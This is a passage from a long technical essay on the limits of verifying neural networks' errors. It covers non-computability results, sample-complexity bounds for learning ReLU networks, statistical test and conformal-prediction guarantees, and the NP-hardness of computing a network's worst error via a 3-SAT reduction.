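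The theorem also claims that the task stays impossible when the algorithm receives the weights of a perfectly fitted model, but the published proof doesn't establish this. A model that outputs (1, 0) at 1 and (0, 1.000001) at 1.000001 must be extremely steep, and its weights give an upper limit on its steepness. If its output changes by at most L times any change in its input, two measurements with such different fitted answers must be more than 1/L apart, so reading both more finely than that settles whether they are identical. The proof requires the weights to approach fixed values as the gap between the measurements shrinks to zero, which can't happen if the network is continuous. The proof therefore establishes impossibility only for programs that work from the training data alone. That result is still relevant because, in practice, the model is trained on the same rounded data and rarely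 fits it perfectly.

A more important limitation is that the theorem concerns only the *best* range, and a range can be correct without being the best. If all pixels lie between 0 and 1, the range "0 to 1" is correct for every pixel of every picture, though it's useless. A program can do better by treating any two training measurements as the same unless it has confirmed that they are at least a thousandth apart, and making the range cover both pictures. The program always finishes if the comparison allows a little slack, as in the tolerant test for error flags. On the training data, its ranges are never too narrow, though they are sometimes wider than the best range. When two measurements differ by a millionth, the wider range also seems more sensible, since few scanners are that accurate.

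Limiting the steepness of the networks removes this jump. If no network's output can change by more than ten times the change in its input, its outputs at 1 and 1.000001 differ by at most 0.00001, so the best ranges for the two training sets are almost the same. The theorem excludes such limits by assuming that the networks can fit any two examples, however close their inputs are.

### How many digits can an algorithm get right?

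The theorem on ranges belongs to a line of research on problems with inexact input. The mathematician Stephen Smale drew up a list of problems for the 21st century. The ninth asks for a fast algorithm that determines whether a system of linear inequalities over the real numbers has a solution. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The Extended Smale's 9th Problem*, studied a version in which the algorithm can read the numbers only approximately, though to any precision it requests. They also extended it to related minimisation problems, including linear programming, of which the two-pixel problem is an example. For any whole number K above 2, they found a class of linear programs with all of these properties:

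- No algorithm can compute K correct digits of the minimiser for every program in the class.
- Some algorithm computes K − 1 correct digits, but no such algorithm has a limit on its running time, even for programs of a fixed size.
- Some algorithm computes K − 2 correct digits in polynomial time.

So a problem can be easy to solve at one accuracy but impossible at an accuracy a hundred times finer. Bastounis and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can determine on which inputs a given solver fails to reach K digits. This holds even if the algorithm can use an imaginary device that solves the linear programs accurately.

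Colbrook, Antun and Hansen obtained a similar result for neural networks in *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* (2022). They showed that for inverse problems with too few measurements, such as magnetic resonance imaging, accurate networks can exist that no algorithm can compute. Whether an algorithm exists depends on how much accuracy is required.

The barriers for inverse problems are not limited to digital computers. *Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware* (Boche, Fono and Kutyniok, 2022) notes that they remain on a Blum–Shub–Smale machine, an imaginary computer that stores and calculates with exact real numbers, as long as its input is inexact. In the two-pixel problem, too, the only difficulty is finding the sign of δ, and an exact value of δ would make the problem trivial. The obstacle is therefore closer to missing information than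 to the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve even though the program's text is fully known.

Bastounis and colleagues report that non-computability of this kind is not rare in practice, and that standard software fails on basic problems drawn from standard probability distributions. But they also give a reason why the failures often do little harm. In *basis pursuit*, a program looks for the simplest signal that matches the measurements to within a stated noise level. Under a condition that many scientific applications meet, the best accuracy an algorithm can reach quickly lies between half the noise level and a constant multiple of it, which is about as accurate as the classical theory guarantees anyway. A problem that is unsolvable for a whole class of inputs can also be solvable for the inputs somebody needs. For example, the computer-assisted proof of Kepler's conjecture, about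 the densest way to stack equal spheres, relied on linear programs with inexact input.

There is less evidence for interval networks, because the proof relies on training sets constructed by hand and no experiment accompanies it. A real scan consists of thousands of measurements, so two unrelated pictures are unlikely to agree on all of them to within a millionth, and noise makes exact agreement improbable. The more worrying case is two pictures that differ only in a detail the scanner barely registers, such as a small tumour. Their measurements may be nearly identical, and a range that is too narrow would hide the uncertainty a doctor needs to know about. Engineers can guard against this by widening the ranges, even though they can't make the scanner register the tumour.

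### Recovering a network from its samples

The ranges above are only as good as their training data. Boche and colleagues studied the more basic question of whether a learning algorithm can recover the target f from samples when f is itself a neural network and we know how many layers and neurons it has but not its weights. A program for f exists, so Type 1 failure is impossible here, but they proved that no learning algorithm always finds such a program (Type 2 failure).

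Their Theorem 3.7 applies to networks with two or more layers, at least three neurons in the first layer, and any common activation function, such as ReLU. For any learning algorithm, any number of samples n and any distance ε, there is a target network such that, whichever n samples the algorithm receives, the weights it returns are more than ε away from every set of weights that gives the same function as the target. So no algorithm recovers every such function exactly.

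The distance in this theorem is between weights, and Boche and colleagues point out that networks with very different weights can compute nearly the same function. For example, three ReLU neurons can produce a flat line with one spike a billionth high, whose sides have a slope of 1,000. That slope requires large weights, but a flat line without the spike does not. The two functions never differ by more than a billionth, so an algorithm that has read its samples to eight decimal places can't tell them apart, and the difference would hardly matter to someone using the model.

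If a tolerance ε is allowed, the failure on the training data disappears. Theorem 4.5 in the preprint (4.4 in the journal) gives an algorithm that takes any n samples of the target network and outputs a network that is within ε of the right answer at each of them. The algorithm in the proof lists all networks of the right shape whose weights are fractions, tests each one on the samples, and stops at the first that fits. The search always ends, because some network on the list has weights close enough to the target's. Boche and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a practical training method, and that a guarantee on the training data alone means little, since a program could meet it by storing the samples and looking them up.

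Theorem 4.6 in the preprint (4.5 in the journal) extends the guarantee to inputs near the training points. It assumes an upper limit on the size of the target's weights and an activation function with limited steepness. The algorithm can then compute a radius r such that the learned network is within ε of f at every input closer than r to a training input.

Bounded weights limit how steep a network can be. A network with one input, three hidden ReLU neurons and weights between −2 and 2 has a slope of at most 12, because each neuron contributes at most 2 × 2 = 4. If the learned network is within 0.05 of f at every training input, its error at a distance r from one of those inputs is at most 0.05 + 24r, because the network and f can each change by 12r in opposite directions. This stays below 0.1 as long as r is less than about 0.002. If the training inputs form a grid fine enough that every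 point in the domain is within this distance of one of them, the error is at most 0.1 everywhere.

This bound holds at every input and is consistent with the impossibility theorems. However, the radius shrinks quickly as networks grow. With ten layers that each take in 100 numbers, and weights up to 1, the same calculation allows a slope of 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ and gives a radius of about 10⁻²². Real networks are usually much less steep, but a guarantee has to cover the steepest network the assumption allows. The number of grid points also grows very fast with the number of inputs, as the next section explains.

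For networks whose weights and inputs are whole numbers, Boche and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.9 of the preprint that some algorithm recovers f exactly on all whole-number inputs if it receives a suitable set of samples. This is weaker than it sounds, because the input of a single sample can be enough to identify f. One can number all such networks and use the target's number as the input, but choosing that input requires already knowing f. Theorem 4.10 allows arbitrary samples but guarantees correct outputs only on those samples.

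Two other results concern learning in general. *Learnability Can Be Undecidable* (Ben-David, Hrubeš, Moran and colleagues, 2019) describes a learning problem whose learnability can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics. *Undecidability of Learnability* (Caro, 2021) shows that no algorithm can determine, for every computable family of models, whether it can be learned from examples. These results rule out a universal test of whether a learning method will work, but they don't show that the error of any particular trained model is unknowable, since learnability in this sense mostly concerns average error.

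The guarantee in Theorem 4.6 depends on what one assumes about f. The arch isn't a ReLU network, because it is curved, but the guarantee is easy to extend to it. The radius calculation uses only steepness, and the arch's slope never exceeds 1. Boche and colleagues also expect guarantees to be possible for other targets, given suitable conditions on the target and the data. But nobody can calculate how steeply a radiologist's judgement changes from one X-ray to another. It may change abruptly between two scans that look almost the same, and then the radius is wrong.

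## How much do finitely many tests reveal about the untested inputs?

A grid of correct answers fine enough to limit a model's error everywhere requires few tests if the model has only one input. A thousand evenly spaced tests put every number between 0 and 1 within about 0.0005 of a tested one. With ten such inputs, even a billion tests leave most of the domain much farther than that from any tested point.

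### A bump between the tests

Suppose a model has ten inputs, each a number between 0 and 1. If we cut each input's range into ten equal parts, the domain splits into 10¹⁰ (ten billion) cells. A billion tests can reach at most a billion of these cells, so at least nine billion remain untested.

Suppose the model outputs 0 everywhere and 0 was the right answer in every test. The target may be 0 everywhere, which would make the model perfect, or it may have a cone-shaped bump in an untested cell. The centre of a cell is 0.05 from the nearest wall, so a cone with slope K can rise from 0 at the wall to 0.05·K at the centre. With K = 10, the model would be off by 0.5 there. Both targets give the same test results, so no calculation based on them can distinguish the two. The same is true for any other model that has passed all its tests, because the target may equal the model plus a bump.

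Limiting the error requires an upper limit on K, the slope of the difference between f and f̂. The model's weights limit only the model's own slope, and K also depends on the target. With a test at the centre of every cell, no input is more than 0.05·√10 (about 0.16) from a test, so no error exceeds the largest one found by more than 0.16·K. But this takes ten billion tests, and halving the 0.16 takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many. For the small greyscale pictures, which have 784 pixels, splitting each pixel's range into just a dark half and a light half gives 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶.

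The bump fills about 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ of the domain, so a billion tests at random inputs would have roughly a 1 in 4,000 chance of hitting it. It adds only about 10⁻¹⁵·K to the average error. Someone whose inputs arrive at random from the whole domain will probably never notice the bump, but it matters to someone whose inputs keep falling in that one cell or who faces an attacker looking for it.

### How many samples would a guarantee take?

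Sometimes we know that the target is itself a neural network, for example when somebody tries to copy a commercial model by sending it queries. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) proved in *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable* that this knowledge is not enough to rule out the bump.

In their setting, the target can be any ReLU network with d inputs between 0 and 1, L layers (at least three), up to 3d neurons per layer, and weights between −c and c. The learner chooses m inputs, receives the exact value of f at each, and outputs any function it likes. It has unlimited computing time. It succeeds if its worst-case error is at most ε for every target of this kind. Their Theorem 1.1 says that success requires

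m ≥ ( c^L · (3d)^(L−1) / (1536 · d · ε) )^d.

Because d is in the exponent, the number grows exponentially as inputs are added. The proof that small networks can produce the hidden bump goes roughly as follows.

1. For a bump centred at y, let hᵢ = 1 − M·|xᵢ − yᵢ| for each input xᵢ. This is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 at a distance of 1/M.
2. Add up the hᵢ, subtract d − 1, and apply ReLU. At the centre the sum is d, so the output is 1. If any input is more than 1/M away from the centre, its hᵢ is negative and the others are at most 1, so the output is 0.
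3. Use the remaining layers to make the bump taller. Each layer can copy the bump into all 3d neurons and add up the copies with weight c, which makes it 3d·c times as tall.
4. Choose M large enough that the domain has room for more separate bumps than there are samples. At least one of these places then contains no sample.

If the learner's samples are all 0, the target may still have a bump where no sample was taken, or the same bump turned upside down. Whatever the learner outputs at the bump's tip, its error is at least the bump's height for one of these two targets.

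Choosing the samples more cleverly doesn't avoid this. If the learner picks each input based on the earlier answers, then as long as every answer is 0, it picks the same inputs as it would if the target were 0 everywhere, so the bump can sit where none of those inputs fall. Choosing at random doesn't help much either. If the bump is equally likely to be in any of the example's ten billion cells, any billion tests find it with a probability of at most 10%, because they reach at most a tenth of the cells. So for any random scheme with a billion tests, there is some cell where it finds the bump with a probability of at most 10%. Measuring the target's slope at each sample as well as its value doesn't help, because the slope away from the bump is also 0.

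Berner and colleagues give the example of d = 15 inputs, c = 2, L = 7 layers and a tolerance of 1/1024. For this tolerance, the formula simplifies to

m ≥ 2^d · c^(dL) · (3d)^(d(L−2)) = 2¹⁵ · 2¹⁰⁵ · 45⁷⁵ ≈ 10¹⁶⁰.

This is roughly the square of the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is usually estimated at about 10⁸⁰. Each further layer would multiply the bound by 90¹⁵, or about 10²⁹.

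Theorem 1.4 gives an upper bound of the same form. With the same limits on the network, some algorithm succeeds with

m = ( d · c^L · (3d)^(L−1) / ε )^d

samples, which is about 10²⁴³ in the example. The algorithm is the grid again. It samples the centre of every cell and outputs that value throughout the cell. There is a wide gap between 10¹⁶⁰ and 10²⁴³, and Berner and colleagues suspect that neither bound is the best possible. But both grow in proportion to (1/ε)^d, so with fifteen inputs, halving the tolerance takes 2¹⁵ = 32,768 times as many samples, even for the best conceivable learner.

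These numbers depend heavily on how steep the networks are allowed to be. With seven layers of 45 neurons, weights of up to 2 allow slopes of about 4 × 10¹². If the squares of the weights in each layer sum to at most 4, the slope can't exceed 2⁷ = 128, and the lower bound falls from 10¹⁶⁰ to about 7 × 10¹⁵, which is still far too many samples to collect. At a tolerance of 0.02, however, the formula gives less than one sample, so it doesn't show that many samples are needed, while the grid method would still use about 10⁶⁶. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that under stricter limits on the weights, the exponential growth appears only at very small tolerances.

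The obstacle here is missing information, so it would remain even if P equalled NP. Earlier proofs that networks are hard to learn mostly concerned running time, and some relied on unproven assumptions from cryptography. The number of samples needed also depends greatly on how error is measured. If the learner only has to keep the average squared error small, that number grows no faster than a fixed power of d.

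### Spikes in trained networks

The theorem shows that every learner fails on some target, but that target might never come up. Berner and colleagues therefore also trained networks to see whether such errors occur in practice.

In one experiment, the target was log(sin(50x) + 2) + sin(5x), a wavy function of one variable. A 22-layer network trained on 1,000 random samples had an average error of 0.0028 and a worst error of 0.19, nearly 70 times as large. An enlarged graph shows narrow regions where the network departs from the target. The worst error was the largest found at about 17 million random points, which is plenty for one variable. With ten variables, such a search would itself miss most of the domain.

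In a larger set of experiments, a "student" network learned from the outputs of a "teacher" network with random weights. The teachers had five layers and either one or three inputs, with 40 teachers for each number of inputs. Berner and colleagues gave the students between 100 and 100,000 samples and varied the students' width and other training settings, for 8,640 runs in total. For each sample size, they reported the error of the best training method on its most difficult teacher. This worst-case error was always clearly larger than the average error, and with one input it seemed to stop improving as samples were added. In one case with 100 samples, the average error was 0.00024 and the worst was 0.0027, because the teacher had spikes that fell between the samples.

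These experiments show that spikes can occur without anyone designing them. But an error of 0.0027 would be harmless in many applications, and one or three inputs are too few to test the exponential growth the theorem predicts. Berner and colleagues do not establish whether learners do badly on most targets or only on a few. Their proof covers only fully connected ReLU networks, not the transformers used in current language models.

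Other assumptions about the target make the problem easy. Berner and colleagues give the example of polynomials in one variable, where m samples determine any polynomial of degree less than m. If we know that the target's degree is at most 2, the three samples of the arch at 0, 0.5 and 1 determine x(1 − x) exactly. This assumption rules out the rival target from the first section, which added 64·x(x − 0.5)(x − 1) and so has degree 3. Similar results hold for polynomials in many variables if most of their coefficients are zero. A developer who knew the target was close to a polynomial could fit one and then convert it into a network, although this would be very different from ordinary deep learning. However, we have no reason to think that a radiologist's judgement is a low-degree polynomial in the brightness of 784 pixels.

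### What a run of passes does show

We can learn much more from tests about how often a model fails. Suppose we draw n inputs independently from some distribution and the model passes on all of them. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of n passes is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is about e⁻³, or 5%, when p = 3/n, and lower when p is higher. So after n passes, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. This limit is 0.3% after a thousand passes and three in a billion after a billion passes.

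This rule doesn't depend on the number of inputs to the model, so it works as well for pictures with 784 pixels as for the tent. The hidden bump is consistent with the rule because it would cause failures far less often than three times in a billion if inputs were spread evenly.

When some tests fail, *Are all models wrong?* (Müller, Luo and Barber, 2025) uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the true failure rate. With 95% confidence, the true rate is at most √(ln 20 / (2n)) above the rate observed in n tests. For 1,000 tests, this margin is about 3.9 percentage points, so a model that failed 5% of them has, with the same confidence, a true failure rate of at most 8.9%. The margin is much wider than the 0.3 points for a model that failed no tests, because the inequality has to hold for any number of failures.

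Both calculations hold only if nobody used the test results to adjust the model, and only for the distribution that supplied the tests. Suppose a chest X-ray model passes all 3,000 test scans from one hospital, so its failure rate there is at most 0.1%. If another hospital sees some kinds of scan up to ten times as often, the failure rate there could reach 1%. If the second hospital uses a scanner that the first never had, the tests put no limit on the failure rate there. An attacker who chooses the inputs can make the model fail every time, even if it rarely fails otherwise. Cryptographers have also shown that, under standard assumptions, someone could plant errors in a model that no efficient test would find.

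A model with a low overall failure rate can also fail often in a small group. If one patient in a hundred has a rare condition, 1,000 tests include about ten such patients. If the model passes all ten, its failure rate for this group could still be as high as about 26%. There are usually no tests on the individual patient being treated.

### Prediction ranges for each patient

Statisticians have studied whether a model can nevertheless give each patient a range that is probably right for that patient. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, use the example of a doctor who tells patients how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. A method called *split conformal prediction* produces such ranges from any model:

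1. Train the model on some of the patients and set aside the rest, say 99 of them.
2. For each of the 99, record the distance between the model's prediction and the actual outcome.
3. Take the 95th smallest of these distances. Suppose it is 4 mmHg.
4. Give each new patient the model's prediction plus or minus 4 mmHg.

The new patient's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th among the hundred errors, so it is among the 95 smallest with probability 95%. This holds for every distribution of patients and outcomes. The draws need not be independent, as long as every ordering of the patients is equally likely, a condition statisticians call *exchangeability*.

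However, the 95% is an average over patients. If one patient in twenty is under 25, the range could be wrong for all of them and right for everyone else, and it would still be right for 95% of patients. A patient would prefer a range with a 95% chance of being right for people with exactly their measurements.

Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful method can guarantee this for every distribution. If the measurements vary continuously, so that no two patients are exactly alike, any method with this guarantee must give ranges of infinite expected length at almost every input. The argument resembles the one about the hidden bump. Take 1,000 training patients, and a group of very similar people who make up a millionth of the population. There is at most a 0.1% chance that any of them is in the training data. Now imagine a second world where the drug changes the blood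 pressure of everyone in this group by some amount y, and nothing else differs. A method with a 95% guarantee must include y in this group's ranges at least 95% of the time in the second world. But the training data are the same in both worlds at least 99.9% of the time, so the method must include y at least 94.9% of the time in the first world too. This is true for every y, however large, so the ranges must be infinitely long on average.

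Real measurements have finitely many digits, so they can repeat exactly, but repeats help only if they are common. The same argument still applies to an exact picture that appears once in a billion scans when there are a million training examples. If the outcome is confined to a limited scale, the range must cover about 95% of that scale on average.

Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, that the range be right 95% of the time in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. An easy way to meet it is to use ranges that are right 99.5% of the time overall. The misses then affect 0.5% of the population, and even if they all fall in one group of 10%, the range is right for 95% of that group. Barber and colleagues proved that for continuous inputs no method does essentially better than this on average width.

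They consider such ranges far too wide in general. The width depends on how often large errors occur. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 99.5% range is only 43% wider than a 95% range, but if extreme outcomes are frequent, it can be many times wider. Smaller groups also require more data. Split conformal prediction needs at least 199 held-out patients to give a finite range at 99.5%, and it would need about 20 million to protect every group that makes up a millionth of the population.

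Several weaker guarantees survive:

- The average guarantee over all patients always holds.
- A hospital can fix a list of groups beforehand, such as men under 25 and men from 25 to 35, and apply the method to each group separately.
- It can protect every sufficiently large group in a simple family, such as all groups of patients whose measurements lie within some distance of a given point. Each patient then gets the widest range that any of their groups needs. With enough data, these ranges come close to the narrowest of their kind.
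- If the distribution of outcomes changes smoothly with the measurements, ranges can approach the right coverage at each input as the data grow.

The amount of data needed for a simple family of groups depends on the number of measurements per patient. For groups defined by distance, Barber and colleagues show that a slightly stronger form of the guarantee is no better than the easy solution if the number of measurements per patient is more than twice the number of training patients.

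*Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes further attempts to relax the requirement. Some add assumptions about how the errors are distributed. Others ensure that the particular training data in use give good ranges, but still average over future patients.

If patients with the same measurements respond differently, we could define f(x) as their median response. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) shows that, without assumptions about the distribution, estimating this median is as hard as predicting a single patient's outcome. The connection is simple in one direction, because a range that misses the median lies entirely on one side of it and so misses a new patient's outcome at least half the time. A range that contains 97.5% of outcomes therefore contains the median at least 95% of the time.

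### Could another model do better?

When a model fails too many tests, its developers may want to know whether a better model of the same type exists. This can be harder to determine by testing than the current model's failure rate. Müller and colleagues looked for a lower bound on the smallest error that any model in a class can achieve. If the class is too simple to fit the n available examples perfectly, a positive lower bound always exists. If it is flexible enough to fit far more than n² examples, no method gives a useful bound.

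A large network may do badly on every test while the tests give no evidence that all networks of its type are flawed. Suppose we have 1,000 tests and a type of network that can fit any 100 million examples perfectly. Draw a list of 100 million examples from the real distribution, then pick 1,000 from the list at random, allowing repeats. Some network of this type is right on the whole list, so a method that gives a lower bound on the error of all such networks with 95% confidence can report a positive bound at most 5% of the time. The chance of picking the same example twice is only about 0.5%, and without repeats the picks have the same distribution as 1,000 fresh examples. On fresh examples, the method can therefore report a positive bound at most 5.5% of the time, compared with 5% for a method that ignores the data and reports one at random.

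### Is the independence assumption circular?

The guarantees for failure rates and prediction ranges all assume that later inputs come from the same source as the tests. Kim and Kang (2026) argue in the preprint *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI* that relying on such an assumption is circular when the target is a true probability, such as the chance of rain tomorrow. Their argument concerns PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the standard theory of how many independent samples are needed to make a small average error likely.

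Counting how often a forecast of 30% is wrong requires knowing the true chance of rain on each day. Observing the weather isn't enough to determine this, since a dry day is compatible with a chance of 30% or 50%. Kim and Kang say that the independence assumption gets around this by assuming that the chance is the same every day, which is already a claim about what the machine is supposed to learn. No finite record can prove this claim. They conclude that a machine relying on it hasn't learned the probability and is at best lucky to be right, although they accept that PAC bounds are very useful in practice.

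The usual reply to objections of this kind is that the guarantee holds if the draws are independent and isn't meant to prove that they are. Assuming that the chance of rain is the same every day also leaves open whether that chance is, say, 30% or 90%, and a thousand days of records can distinguish the two.

The proof also has a gap, because it treats identically distributed daily chances as equal. If a coin toss each morning set the day's chance of rain to either 20% or 80%, the daily chances would be independent and identically distributed but not all equal. The theorem doesn't apply to the 3/n rule when the tester can look up the right answer to each test, because the tester can then count the failures.

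Testers can sometimes make the assumption true by how they choose the test inputs. If a hospital has 100,000 archived scans and uses a random number generator to pick 1,000 of them, with repeats allowed, the draws are independent whatever the scans are like. If the model passes all 1,000 tests, the hospital can be 95% confident that the failure rate in the archive is at most 0.3%. Testing on the archive can't show whether next year's scans will resemble it.

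## How hard is it to compute the worst error when the network's weights are known?

Tests can miss a narrow bump because they only sample the model's outputs. Someone who has the network's weights and a formula for the target can calculate the worst error over the whole domain. This works for any *feed-forward* ReLU network, in which numbers pass once through a fixed stack of layers. The calculation always finishes, but for a large network it may take too long to be practical.

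### One linear piece at a time

A ReLU neuron is on when it outputs a positive number and off when it outputs 0. If we fix which neurons are on, we can replace each max(0, t) with t for the neurons that are on and 0 for those that are off, which leaves a linear formula.

The tent, max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 0.5), has two neurons and therefore four on-off patterns. The last column compares the tent with the arch x(1 − x).

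| max(0, x) | max(0, x − 0.5) | Inputs with this pattern | Output | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | 0 to 0.5 | x | 0.25 |
| on | on | 0.5 to 1 | 1 − x | 0.25 |
| off | off | only 0 | 0 | 0 |
| off | on | none | | |

The worst error is 0.25, the largest entry in the last column. The rows cover the whole domain, so this calculation rules out a larger error anywhere, which the search through fractions does not.

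The same method works for any ReLU network on a box-shaped domain:

1. Choose an on-off pattern for the neurons.
2. For each neuron, write down the linear inequality that makes it on or off. Together with the limits of the domain, these inequalities describe all inputs with that pattern.
3. Find the largest values of f̂ − f and f − f̂ among those inputs.
4. Repeat for every pattern and keep the largest value.

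If the target is constant or linear, step 3 is a linear program, solvable in polynomial time. If the target is a ReLU network, we can join the two networks into one that outputs their difference. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar construction for checking whether two networks are equivalent. A polynomial target such as the arch makes step 3 harder, but an algorithm still exists, because Alfred Tarski proved that a computer can decide any statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and comparison.

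The linear programs that Bastounis and colleagues studied were unsolvable only because the algorithm had to work from approximations of their numbers. A network's weights are fractions that a computer stores exactly, so an algorithm can compare the worst error with any threshold, even when the two are equal.

The method is hard to carry out because a network with n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Many of these patterns may contain no inputs, as in the last row of the table, but the method still has to determine which ones.

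### A logic puzzle inside a network

A cleverer method might avoid going through the patterns, but it would also solve *3-SAT*, a problem for which nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm. A 3-SAT formula has n variables, each true or false, and m clauses. Each clause joins three literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Every problem in NP reduces to 3-SAT.

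To turn a formula into a network, give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A literal has the value x if it is a variable and 1 − x if it is a negated one. Each clause with literal values l₁, l₂ and l₃ then gets a score:

min(1, l₁ + l₂ + l₃) = 1 − max(0, 1 − l₁ − l₂ − l₃).

When the inputs are all 0 or 1, the score is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. But if every input is 0.5, the literals in each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause gets the full score, whatever the formula. To discourage such inputs, the network subtracts a penalty for each input t:

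min(t, 1 − t) = t − max(0, 2t − 1).

This is the tent again. It is 0 when t is 0 or 1, and positive in between.

Let S be the sum of the clause scores minus the sum of the penalties. S can't exceed m, and it equals m only if every penalty is 0 (so the inputs encode a true-or-false assignment) and every clause is true. The network can therefore reach m exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

To turn this into a question about error, let the target be the constant −n. Each penalty is at most 1/2, so S never falls below −n/2, and the error at every input is S + n. The worst error is m + n if the formula is satisfiable, and smaller if it isn't. (With a target of 0, a very negative S could also count as a large error.)

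Take the formula "(A or B or C) and (not A or not B or C)", with n = 3 and m = 2. The network computes

S = 2 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c) − max(0, a + b − c − 1) − (the penalties for a, b and c).

| Input (a, b, c) | Clause scores | Penalties | S | Error against −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 and 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| (1, 0.2, 0) | 1 and 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
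| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 and 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The first row reaches m + n = 5, so the formula is satisfiable, with A true and B and C false.

When no assignment works, S is at most m − 1, provided that each clause has three different variables. Rounding each number in any input to the nearer of 0 and 1 gives an assignment, which must make some clause false. If rounding moved that clause's three inputs by a total distance of r, then its literals added up to r before rounding, and so did the penalties for its inputs. If r is at most 1, the clause falls short by 1 − r and the penalties subtract r, for a total loss of 1. If r is more than 1, the penalties alone subtract more than 1. For example, the eight possible clauses on three variables can't all be true at once, and their network has a worst error of 10 instead of 11.

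An algorithm that computed the worst error to within 0.4 would therefore solve 3-SAT. The network needs only one hidden layer (a layer between the inputs and the output), with two neurons per variable and one per clause. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses needs a network of 600 neurons, which is tiny by modern standards. If P ≠ NP, no algorithm computes the worst error of all such networks in polynomial time.

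### The original proof and its repair

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a program for verifying ReLU networks. The program decides whether some input within stated limits produces an output within stated limits, a problem the paper claims is NP-complete. Whether the error reaches a threshold is a question of this type.

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, agreed with the claim but found gaps in both halves of the proof. NP requires a short proof for every "yes" answer. Katz and colleagues used the input itself as that proof, but an input consists of real numbers, and they didn't explain why a suitable one should have few enough digits to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead used the on-off pattern, which takes one bit per neuron and can be checked by solving a single linear program. Their argument also implies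 that a short input exists, because a solvable linear program with rational coefficients always has a solution made of fractions with reasonably few digits.

The second gap concerned the test for inputs that are neither true nor false. Katz and colleagues used

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x + ε − 1)

for a small ε, and claimed that on inputs between 0 and 1 the result lies between 0 and ε only when x is close to 0 or 1. With ε = 0.1 and x = 0.5, however, both terms are 0, so the test accepts 0.5. In fact it accepts every number from 0 to 1. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with

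max(0, 1/2 − x) + max(0, x − 1/2) − 1/2,

which is 0 only at 0 and 1. Between them it is the tent turned upside down. Katz and colleagues repaired this gap in a different way in a longer version of their paper, but left the first one open.

Sälzer and Lange also proved that the problem remains NP-hard for very simple networks. Their journal version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), uses a network much like S to prove this for networks with one hidden layer and one output. The problem is also NP-hard when the weights and constants can take only three values (one negative, one positive and 0), although that proof needs more layers. Limiting the number of ReLU neurons makes the problem easy, because it also limits the number of patterns to try.

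Checking a smaller region doesn't make the problem easy in general either. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) showed in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that hard networks with one hidden layer exist for every input region that contains a small ball. Checking only the pictures that differ from a given one by at most 1% in each pixel may therefore be as hard as checking all pictures.

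### Rough answers and slopes

One might settle for an estimate of the worst error that is right to within a factor of ten. This is no easier. Add one more neuron to the network for 3-SAT, so that it outputs

T = max(0, S − m + 1),

and let the target be 0. If the formula is satisfiable, S reaches m and the worst error is 1. If it isn't, S never exceeds m − 1, so T is 0 everywhere and the network makes no errors at all. An algorithm that estimated the worst error to within a factor of ten, or a million, could tell these cases apart, because a million times 0 is still 0. Even the question "is this network right everywhere?" is therefore hard.

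Random tests are useless here because T is positive only at inputs whose coordinates' distances from a satisfying assignment add up to less than 1. With 100 variables and a single satisfying assignment, such inputs make up at most 1/100! of the domain, or about 10⁻¹⁵⁸. This is the hidden bump of the previous section, except that we now know the network's weights.

Weng and colleagues proved in 2018 that the largest output is hard to approximate when networks can have any number of layers. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), Froese, Grillo and colleagues proved that approximating it within any factor is NP-hard even with one hidden layer.

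Error bounds that rely on a limit to the network's steepness face the same difficulty. The exact limit is the network's *Lipschitz constant*, the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that causes it. Multiplying limits for the individual layers quickly gives an upper bound, but it can be enormous, like the slope of 10²⁰ for the ten-layer network earlier. According to Froese and colleagues, Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer, using ordinary Euclidean distance. Froese and colleagues extended this result to many other measures of distance.

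With two hidden layers, approximating the Lipschitz constant within any constant factor is also NP-hard, a result that Froese and colleagues attribute partly to Jordan and Dimakis (2020). This is because the network T is flat across the puzzle's domain exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

### Fewer inputs or narrower layers

The network for 3-SAT has one input per variable, so formulas with many variables need networks with many inputs. The worst error is easier to compute when a network has few inputs, up to a point. Each neuron in the first hidden layer cuts the domain in two along a flat boundary, and in a low-dimensional space the cuts can't produce every combination of neurons being on or off. A single hidden layer of 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) on-off patterns, but it cuts the domain into at most 101 pieces with one input and at most about 2 × 10¹³ with ten.

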